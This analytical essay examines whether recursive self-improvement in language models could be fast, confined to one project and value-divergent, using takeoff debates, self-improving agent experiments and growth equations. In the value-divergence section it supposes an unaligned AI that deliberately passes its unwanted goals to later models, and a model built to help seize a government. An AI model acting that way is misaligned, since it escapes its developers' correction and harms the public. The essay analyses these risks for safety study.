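# Recursive self-improvement in language models: how fast, how local and how value-divergent it could be

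## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does work that makes AI better at that same work. Today that AI is mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and other data and use them to write, reason and program. The work is the research and engineering behind the next model. The definition applies even if people still do most of that work and the gains are small. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, even counts cases where the gains quickly fade.

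Some people have long expected recursive self-improvement to run fast, happen inside a single project, and end in systems whose values have moved away from ours. These are separate claims, and each needs to be stated so that it could turn out to be false.

### How a language model is made, and by whom

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

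Post-training then shapes the resulting "base model" for use. Developers show it examples of the behaviour they want and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People can judge the outputs, or an automatic check can, such as whether a program runs. Using the finished model is called inference, and a model can solve harder problems if it uses more computing power at this stage to write out intermediate steps. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work through a long task as an "agent". These stages take very different amounts of time, which matters for any claim about speed, and a new frontier model cannot be pretrained in an afternoon.

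Until recently people did nearly all the research behind these steps, but AI now does much of the programming. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the codebase of Anthropic, its developer, and that Anthropic's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. This does not mean they do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out. Some kind of loop therefore already exists, but what it will do is still an open question.

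### From Good's argument to Yudkowsky's claim

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

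The last step of Good's argument is the weak one, because his definition guarantees a better designer but not that each round of design will bring as much improvement as the one before. A machine that is twice as good at research as its predecessor will still make slower progress if its problems are three times as hard. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" because the explosion may never come if ideas get harder to find, or if a shortage of some input such as chips or data holds up the loop.

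They also distinguish several things that writers often conflate. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs, which is arguably true of most technologies. Research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, but the term is more often used loosely for a rapid, self-feeding rise in AI capability. Even a few successful rounds of self-improvement would not show which of these is under way. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, notes that gains over a limited number of generations in a system's ability to improve need not imply sustained acceleration.

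Good's passage gives no timescale for the explosion and does not place it in any one laboratory. Its only comment on values is the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, added the speed and the place in a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He predicted "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected the system to become far smarter than anything else around and quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules). His opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, objected mainly to the word "local".

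### Fast

The obvious way to measure speed is in calendar time, as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, quotes Bostrom's definitions of fast, moderate and slow "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between fast and moderate. A larger problem is that nobody can time a takeoff without a defined start and end. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines both. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Three weeks" and "three years" then become competing predictions, though someone still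 has to judge when AI has reached the 20% threshold.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth instead of calendar time. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows about 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year takes 100%. A fast takeoff would reach the 100% stage without first passing through a stage of roughly 19%. AI Impacts found only one clear case in history, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long.

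"Slow" here means smooth, but the word has misled people into expecting a long wait, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues. In an example from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output and the total was about 1 unit, so with a little ordinary growth in human output, the total doubled over those four years. This takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, even though AI output rose from about a hundredth of human output to three times human output in five years.

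Yudkowsky has a different objection to the test, which is that AI capability could run far ahead while economic output stayed on trend. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but a dangerous system needs no permit. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano put about a one-third chance on a fast takeoff, while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year, with no four-year doubling, until an AI abruptly ended the world. The test can still settle who was right, but it works poorly as a warning because nobody can declare a takeoff fast until output has already doubled in a year.

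A third yardstick is the number of years of past progress that fit into one calendar year. It expresses a quantity's present gain in units of its usual yearly gain, calculated from its history. One candidate quantity is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which rises as a developer needs less training compute (computing power spent on training) to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ten years of such progress in one year would mean a gain of roughly 11,600-fold.

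This measure needs no defined endpoint and can be used while events are still unfolding. Its weakness is that the result depends on which quantity is measured. A could rise sharply while batteries, materials and robots improved at their old pace, and for someone worried about weapons, years of progress in weapons technology would be a more relevant measure. A steady ten years of progress per year would also be fast but not accelerating. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the number keeps rising while staff and chips stay fixed.

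These measures can give different results for the same event. Suppose AI research runs at ten times its old pace for one year and then stalls before firms have used the results. The field would have made a decade of progress in a year, but world output would have hardly changed. Compressed years seem the most useful of these measures for judging the improvement loop itself, provided that the forecaster specifies which quantity's progress is being measured.

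### Local

Locality is the size of the gap between the leader and everyone else. In 2008 Hanson asked, using lawnmowers and cell phones as examples, how much better the best firm's product will be than the second best, the average or the worst. He noted that with more competitors, the best firm exceeds the second best by less but exceeds the average by more, so many weak new developers could make the same industry look more or less local, depending on the comparison. The margin over the second best is the relevant measure for testing the claim that one project will leave all the others behind.

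A given lead in months becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. While A rises 2.5-fold a year, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of about 1.6. If ten years of that progress happened in one year, the same rival would trail by a factor of about 100. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes qualitatively that a faster loop makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Yudkowsky's own bar is a lead worth decades of human technological progress, and a developer that tops the benchmarks by a modest margin for two years falls far short of it.

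The claim also has to specify the boundary of whatever is supposed to lead. Yudkowsky pictured an AI rewriting its own source code, which puts the improvement loop inside one machine from the start. With language models, the loop passes through AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself. The loop could close within one company, or it could run through many companies that learn from each other's work. "Local" therefore has to mean confined to one project or developer. Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether anything would confine improvement in this way.

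### Value-divergent

A model's values, in the minimal sense needed for testing, are whatever it consistently pursues through its choices. A claim that these values have diverged needs a point of comparison. A tester can give the same choices to a model and its predecessor and count the differences, which measures value drift. A tester can also compare the model's behaviour with the developer's intentions, as far as the developer has written them down. Testing whether people at large could accept the model's goals requires evidence about people, which company documents don't provide.

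The comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developer never wanted, and builds its successor to keep that goal. There is no drift between these two generations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists a case of this kind among the dangers, in which a single unaligned AI (one whose goals are not those people meant it to have) deliberately corrupts all the later ones. If the developer instead finds the unwanted goal and trains it out of the successor, there is drift, and everyone should welcome it. A developer might also want a model that helps it seize a government, and get one. That model could have the same values as its predecessor and do what its developer intended, but nearly everyone else would find it intolerable.

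Drift between neighbouring generations is therefore the easiest to measure but, on its own, the least informative. The alarming claim is about value divergence, meaning drift that adds up to goals people could not accept, regardless of which generations it arose in.

### How the claims come apart

Hanson himself forecast rapid improvement shared across the economy. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later scored the debate's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of this forecast, in which the AIs, their owners and the economy around them undergo a "collective FOOM" ("foom" was the debate's slang for an explosion) and no local agent could do the work alone.

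Yudkowsky described a case that is local but faithful. Hanson had written about "friendliness" as if it depended on whether one competitor dominated the rest. Yudkowsky replied that a single mind more powerful than any other can be quite Friendly, his term for having benevolent final goals, if it does not kill people or tell them what to do. He added that Hanson's post was really about local versus global takeoff, and Hanson reworded the sentence Yudkowsky had objected to. A 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky has a separate section on local versus distributed explosions.

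Models' values could diverge even if progress is slow and no developer is ahead. If a dozen evenly matched developers each trained their next model partly on the previous model's outputs, small shifts could accumulate over twenty years into goals that nobody would have chosen.

None of this makes the claims statistically independent. The probability of the full package is

P(fast, local and divergent) = P(fast) × P(local, given fast) × P(divergent, given fast and local).

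If each factor is set to one half for illustration, the product is one in eight. Someone who thinks that speed widens a lead and leaves developers little time to check each successor might raise the two conditional factors to 0.8, which gives 0.32. In both cases, all three together are less likely than speed alone, and a forecaster has to defend each factor separately.

Treating speed, locality and value divergence as one claim leads both sceptics and believers into error. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the intelligence explosion to be the foundational premise of the case for existential risk, finds no system that has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and rejects both the premise and the case. Even if that finding is correct, it bears on speed and on self-improvement without people in the loop, and doesn't count against the case of the dozen developers whose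 models' values drift. Believers make the opposite mistake if they read Anthropic's code figures as a sign of runaway values, because those figures measure the pace of one activity at one company and are no evidence of what Claude pursues.

Definitions can also combine speed with locality. Christiano's post opens by contrasting "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. Hanson's fast, shared future fits neither description. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* bases practical advice on the same pairing. If takeoff is fast, a single actor controls it and the technical safety work must be ready beforehand. If it is slow, many actors compete and more effort should go into steering governments and companies. If takeoff were both fast and shared, the technical work would have to be ready beforehand, and there would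 be very little time to steer the many actors involved.

Careful wording will not end the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Differing definitions explained some of the disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reached very different conclusions.

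## Identifying what a language model can improve about itself

Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites itself, which he called a "seed AI". It would find flaws in its source code that its programmers had missed, and each new version would be better at finding them. This cycle involves only thinking and editing, so someone who pictured it would understandably expect self-improvement to take weeks or hours.

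Language models fit this picture badly. A model's abilities lie in its weights, and a large model has many billions of these numbers. No programmer wrote them, and nobody can work out by inspecting them which ones to change to make the model better at, say, planning experiments. Researchers can edit weights to alter some individual facts or traits, but designing a smarter system is much harder. The model has no advantage over people here, because it cannot see its weights while it runs, and if it read the file that stores them, it would find the same unlabelled numbers that people see.

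Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that complete self-improvement requires a system to recover and modify an adequate description of its own workings. They base this argument on a theorem about programs that can obtain their own source code. They find no evidence that current models can recover and modify such a description. But only complete self-modification requires this ability, and a model can improve a good deal without it.

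A language model can improve its training recipe, the code that defines the network, selects the data and runs the training. This is ordinary source code, far shorter than the list of weights, and models can read and edit it, so part of the seed AI idea still applies. The difference is that, although editing a line takes a minute, nobody knows whether the edit made a better model until a training run has finished. The length of that cycle limits how fast gains can compound.

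### Rewriting the scaffolding

The fastest self-improvement loops change the scaffolding around a model without changing its weights. For example, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), coding agents rewrite their own code over many generations. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It starts with one simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.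 That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a feature that would have helped, and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes the benchmark, starting with ten tasks and continuing to more if it does well. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, up from 20% at the start. The run took about two weeks and produced two agents at a time, or roughly eight hours per agent. The agents' discoveries were sensible but mundane, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

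To test whether the process was recursive or just a long search, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a comparison in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the improved agents were better at making further improvements. However, the starting agent was deliberately bare, and the best one ended up about level with the best open-source agent designed by people, so much of the gain may have been catching up with existing designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the search, also did better with the new scaffolding, scoring 59.5% compared with 19% with the original.

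The run did not reach a clear plateau, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. The gains must have a limit, because better tools can only make fuller use of the abilities a frozen model already has.

### Training on the model's own answers

A second loop does change the weights. The model writes many answers to each question and discards the ones it grades as wrong. Developers then train it on the rest and repeat the process. This can work only if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

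Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured that advantage, which they call the generation–verification gap. If J(f) is the average score of model f, then

gap(f) = J(f after filtering by its own judgement) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 50% of the answers it approves are correct. One round of training on the approved answers can raise its accuracy by roughly the gap between the two, ten percentage points.

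The gap varies widely by task. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, got 8.8% right, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Smaller versions gained almost nothing, apparently because they could not check a finished grid reliably. On trivia questions, the same large model got 41% right but had a gap of less than one point, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't tell whether its answer is right either.

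Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each round consists of sampling answers and a short training run, so the whole process can finish in days. Song and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the answers became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to produce a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to produce one within a large number of attempts. If a model fails to recognise a rare correct answer, the filter removes it and the next version is less likely to write it. These were 2024 models, and today's are much better at judging mathematics, but nothing in the results suggests that size alone prevents the stall.

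### Speeding up the code that AI runs on

A third loop makes existing computations more efficient. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent for this purpose. Engineers supply a program and an evaluator that scores it automatically. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to the code, and the evaluator runs and scores each version. The system stores the best versions in a database and draws on them for the next round of proposals.

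AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's own kernels 23% faster. A kernel is a small program that a chip runs over and over, in this case to multiply large matrices. The change cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the weeks expert engineers would have needed. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.

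Google DeepMind does not say where such gains run out, but the kernel figures imply a limit. If running a kernel 1.23 times as fast saves 1% of training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that time, so even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve can move on to other kernels, but the gain from each is limited in the same way, and experts have usually already optimised the most important ones. The feedback is also weak, since a 1% shorter training run does very little to make the next Gemini better at writing kernels.

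### Designing a successor and its chips

The loop in which a model helps design and train the next model matters most for the old claim. Researchers propose changes to the training recipe, test them on small models, and combine those that work in a full training run, which takes weeks or months. Post-training and evaluation follow. AI can contribute to every step, and the other loops help this one. Better scaffolding lets agents run more experiments, faster kernels reduce the computing time each experiment needs, and filtered answers become training data.

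Nobody has run the self-improvement loop without people, so no saturation point has been observed. In July 2026, Schlak wrote in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

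Two slower loops involve hardware. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that Google was by then using the system regularly to design the next generation of chips. The system also took two days to find a better rule for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months. But a chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured before it can be used to train a model, which usually takes a couple of years.

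Chip production is slower still. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to get a severalfold speedup in its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. That helps engineers plan production, but a new factory still takes years to build. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the Gödel machine, expects this loop to matter most in the end, once robots can operate the machines and tools that build more robots.

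### Why self-training needs an outside check

Song and colleagues' models stalled when they had only their own judgement to go on, and there is a general argument that they had to. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, begin with a model that learns purely by imitating its predecessor. Let Q be the probabilities that the old model gives to different outputs, and R those of the new one. The average training loss is

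H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's outputs are, and training the new model cannot change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's distribution, R, differs from the old model's, Q, and it falls to its minimum of zero when the two are equal. The training loss is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one. Any improvement has to come from something that ranks some outputs above others.

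In practice the copy will be slightly worse, because the new model is trained on only a finite sample. Let V be the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns only from N outputs of the last one, V is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With N = 100, V halves after 69 generations. Real training sets are so large that this average loss would be negligible, but rare outputs are much more easily lost. An output that appears on average once in N samples has a 37% chance of being missing from the training sample, in which case it is lost for good.

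This is a simple case of model collapse, in which generative models can degrade when they train on the outputs of earlier ones. How worrying it is depends on the training procedure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work in which even a tiny fraction of synthetic data caused collapse, and they treat collapse as an obstacle to sustained self-improvement. Zenil and colleagues point out that models tend to degrade when synthetic data replaces the original data, and that keeping the original data and adding synthetic data to it can prevent this. The reading by Zenil and colleagues seems better because it accounts for both sets of results.

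Fresh information also doesn't have to make up a fixed share of each round, a condition that Zenil and colleagues reject as too strong. Whether the original error disappears depends on the cumulative amount of correction. In their model, each generation mixes a share α of outside data with its predecessor's output. If α falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error eventually disappears. By the hundredth round, outside data makes up about 1% of the mix, and only about 1% of the error remains. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error stays forever.

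Zenil and colleagues conclude in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". This doesn't rule out language models, because the term covers any system that builds explicit structures such as programs or equations and tests them, including a neural network that does so. They say that the developers of Fable and Astra, the current flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI, already use methods of this kind. Their argument does exclude self-improvement through a loop in which the model supplies the examples, the targets and the evaluations, but developers who are serious about self-improvement have good reason to avoid such a loop.

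The usual reply to the argument is that tests, proofs and experiments supply what a model lacks when it only imitates itself, and Zenil and colleagues largely accept this. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules decide who won. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model was. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks works on the same principle. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits it with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

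A proof can reveal what was implicit in the facts a system already had, just as factoring a large number reveals something that was always true of it, but learning new facts about the world takes experiments. These are readily available in AI research, because training a small model with a new method is an experiment. It takes computing power, but the result doesn't depend on what the model that proposed the method predicted.

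Checks on research judgement are much weaker. Salvaggio describes a study in which agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did not change course when an approach had plainly failed. They had no automatic test for whether a question was worth asking or whether it was time to start again. Even code, which seems easy to test, often needs a person to read it, and Yang told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

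If another AI acts as the judge, developers still have to check that its judgements are accurate. The survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, cites evidence that the order in which a model sees two answers can bias its verdict. If the judge is also learning, its scores can rise without its judgement becoming more accurate, so developers need a fixed reference to compare it with. A self-improvement loop also gets better only at what its checks measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour.

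### Classifying a "self-improving" system

Companies and researchers apply the label "self-improving" to all of these loops. *What Improves, Who Drives It* offers a way of telling them apart, which starts from the equation

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ).

X is whatever the system changes in round k, Φ is the feedback that guides the change, and I is the "improver", the procedure that proposes, tests and selects changes. X could be a single answer, the model's weights, its scaffolding, the environment it trains in, or the improver itself. Φ could come from people, from tests and other results in the environment, from an AI judge, or from criteria that change over time.

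In terms of the equation, the question about recursion is whether the improver, I, gets better from one round to the next. A rising benchmark score doesn't settle this, because a fixed improver can also produce better and better agents for a while. A proper test starts the old and new improvers from the same system, gives them equal resources, and compares how much each one improves it.

Few researchers have tested whether a revised improver works better than the old one. The survey reports that MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises the policies governing its own updates, gained 7.2 points in its second period with the revised improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five periods, the total gains were 26.2 points with the revised improver and 20.7 with the old one. The revised improver therefore worked better, but the gains per period shrank with both versions, and the comparison didn't count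 the resources used for the revision. A similar test of another system, AIDE², ended with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show which version was better.

By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its scaffolding, guided by coding tests. Its improver gets partly better, because the agents that write the changes improve while the rules for choosing and archiving agents stay fixed. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms using evaluators that engineers provide, and its improver gets substantially better only when Google trains a better Gemini.

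Some announcements are too vague to classify. Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators, co-founded a startup called Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. It intends to build an AI that poses its own research questions, answers them and learns from each cycle. Schlak found the founders guarded about their methods. Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

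## Choosing a growth model

Comparing a revised improver with the old one can show that a loop got better at improving AI over a few rounds. Predicting where the loop leads after twenty or fifty rounds requires a growth model, an equation that relates how fast AI improves to how good it already is. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the underlying question as how much ability an AI gets back when it invests its abilities in improving itself.

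His starting example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which emit more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were emitted late. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

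The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how much each generation adds and how long a generation takes. Yudkowsky used this analogy to sketch three futures for AI. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 and self-improvement dies out. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, because the AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories. He left the equations as an open problem.

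### Jones's equation

Most of the equations that researchers now use come from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how technology advances across a whole economy. For AI research, his equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ describes how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

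Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β).

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the one before, so steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. When L grows exponentially, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as L. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a guide to measuring these quantities, calls λ/β the returns to research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that the return is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

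### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of labour then depends on the computing power available to run the AI, C, and on how much research the AI gets done with each unit of it. If a doubling of A lets the same chips do twice as much research, then L = C·A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A doubles the AI labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining problems harder, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. It is exponential if the two are equal and slows down if λ is smaller.

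Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6, that is about 7% less time if β = 0.5 and about 11% more if β = 0.75.

A loop just over the threshold can still be slow. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, A reaches infinity in the model after about 7.5 years. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 3.7 years. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" would require a much faster start or a much larger gap between λ and β.

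A loop below the self-sustaining threshold can still make a great difference. With β = 0.75 and a first doubling of six months, AI researchers whose labour grows with A would achieve a thousandfold gain in a little over eight years. A fixed number of human researchers starting at the same pace would need about 130 years, because each doubling would take 68% longer than the last.

Papers on this subject define r in two ways. Erdil and colleagues use it for λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The two are easy to confuse because the threshold for accelerating growth is 1 on both definitions, but their values differ. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give 1.2 on the first definition and 1.1 on the second. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25,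 λ/β would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the last, and the blow-up would be almost 15 years away instead of 7.5.

### What the simple version leaves out

The substitution L = C·A is a strong assumption, because A rises as training takes less compute, and more efficient training need not lead to proportionally more research. Cunningham and colleagues handle this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their model, two feedback loops contribute to the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A: past discoveries affect new ones directly, and they also make AI better at research. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, and growth accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1.

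With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the direct loop contributes 1−β, or 0.5, and the loop through AI labour contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.1. But if a 1% rise in A produced only 0.5% more useful AI labour, the second loop would contribute 0.3, the total would be 0.8, and growth would not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that elasticities can change as AI improves, so growth could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

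Other feedback loops can raise the total. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) links several research sectors and lets higher economic output pay for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. The simple equation holds C fixed, so it models only what software could do alone. It also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the AI researchers.

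In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to treating λ in the equation as constant. A constant λ implies that enough researchers could produce any speed of progress. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing up a job and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

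If these tools improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but faster than A, Trammell finds that growth still explodes, only later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for people, because human research staffs grew slowly enough for the tools to keep up, whereas AI labour could multiply within months. Researchers have barely studied how fast the tools can improve.

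### Growth in discrete cycles

In Jones's equation with AI labour, every loop that accelerates also reaches infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) shows that this is a side effect of how economists write the equation. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually outruns every exponential, but A is still finite on every date. Ord reserves the term "singular" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

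Even a continuous model can accelerate without being singular. If dA/dt = f(A), then a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times,

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from today's A to infinity.

The total is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for f(A) = A·log(A). In the second case, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at all times. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought this second form more plausible because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

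Within continuous models, super-exponential growth that stays finite is a narrow special case. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the time needed to go around the loop. An AI can't benefit from a better successor until somebody has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and writes the loop as a series of steps,

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If f(A) = A², a very strong feedback, and A starts at 2 with one step per month, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The continuous equation with the same rule and starting value would reach infinity halfway through the first month. The stepped version never reaches infinity, because any period contains a finite number of steps and each adds a finite amount.

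Updating the AI at intervals also removes the infinity from the loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but growth is still extremely fast. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after 7.5 years. With the same initial growth rate but updates only every three months, A would have risen about two-million-fold by that date and would be more than doubling every quarter.

For A to reach infinity at a finite date, the steps themselves have to get shorter. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle, Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

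T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and

A₁, A₂, A₃, … rises past every finite level.

Ord calls the requirement on T the Zeno condition. If it fails, the loop completes only finitely many cycles by any given date, however much each cycle adds. The requirement on A is the boundlessness condition. If it fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many cycles.

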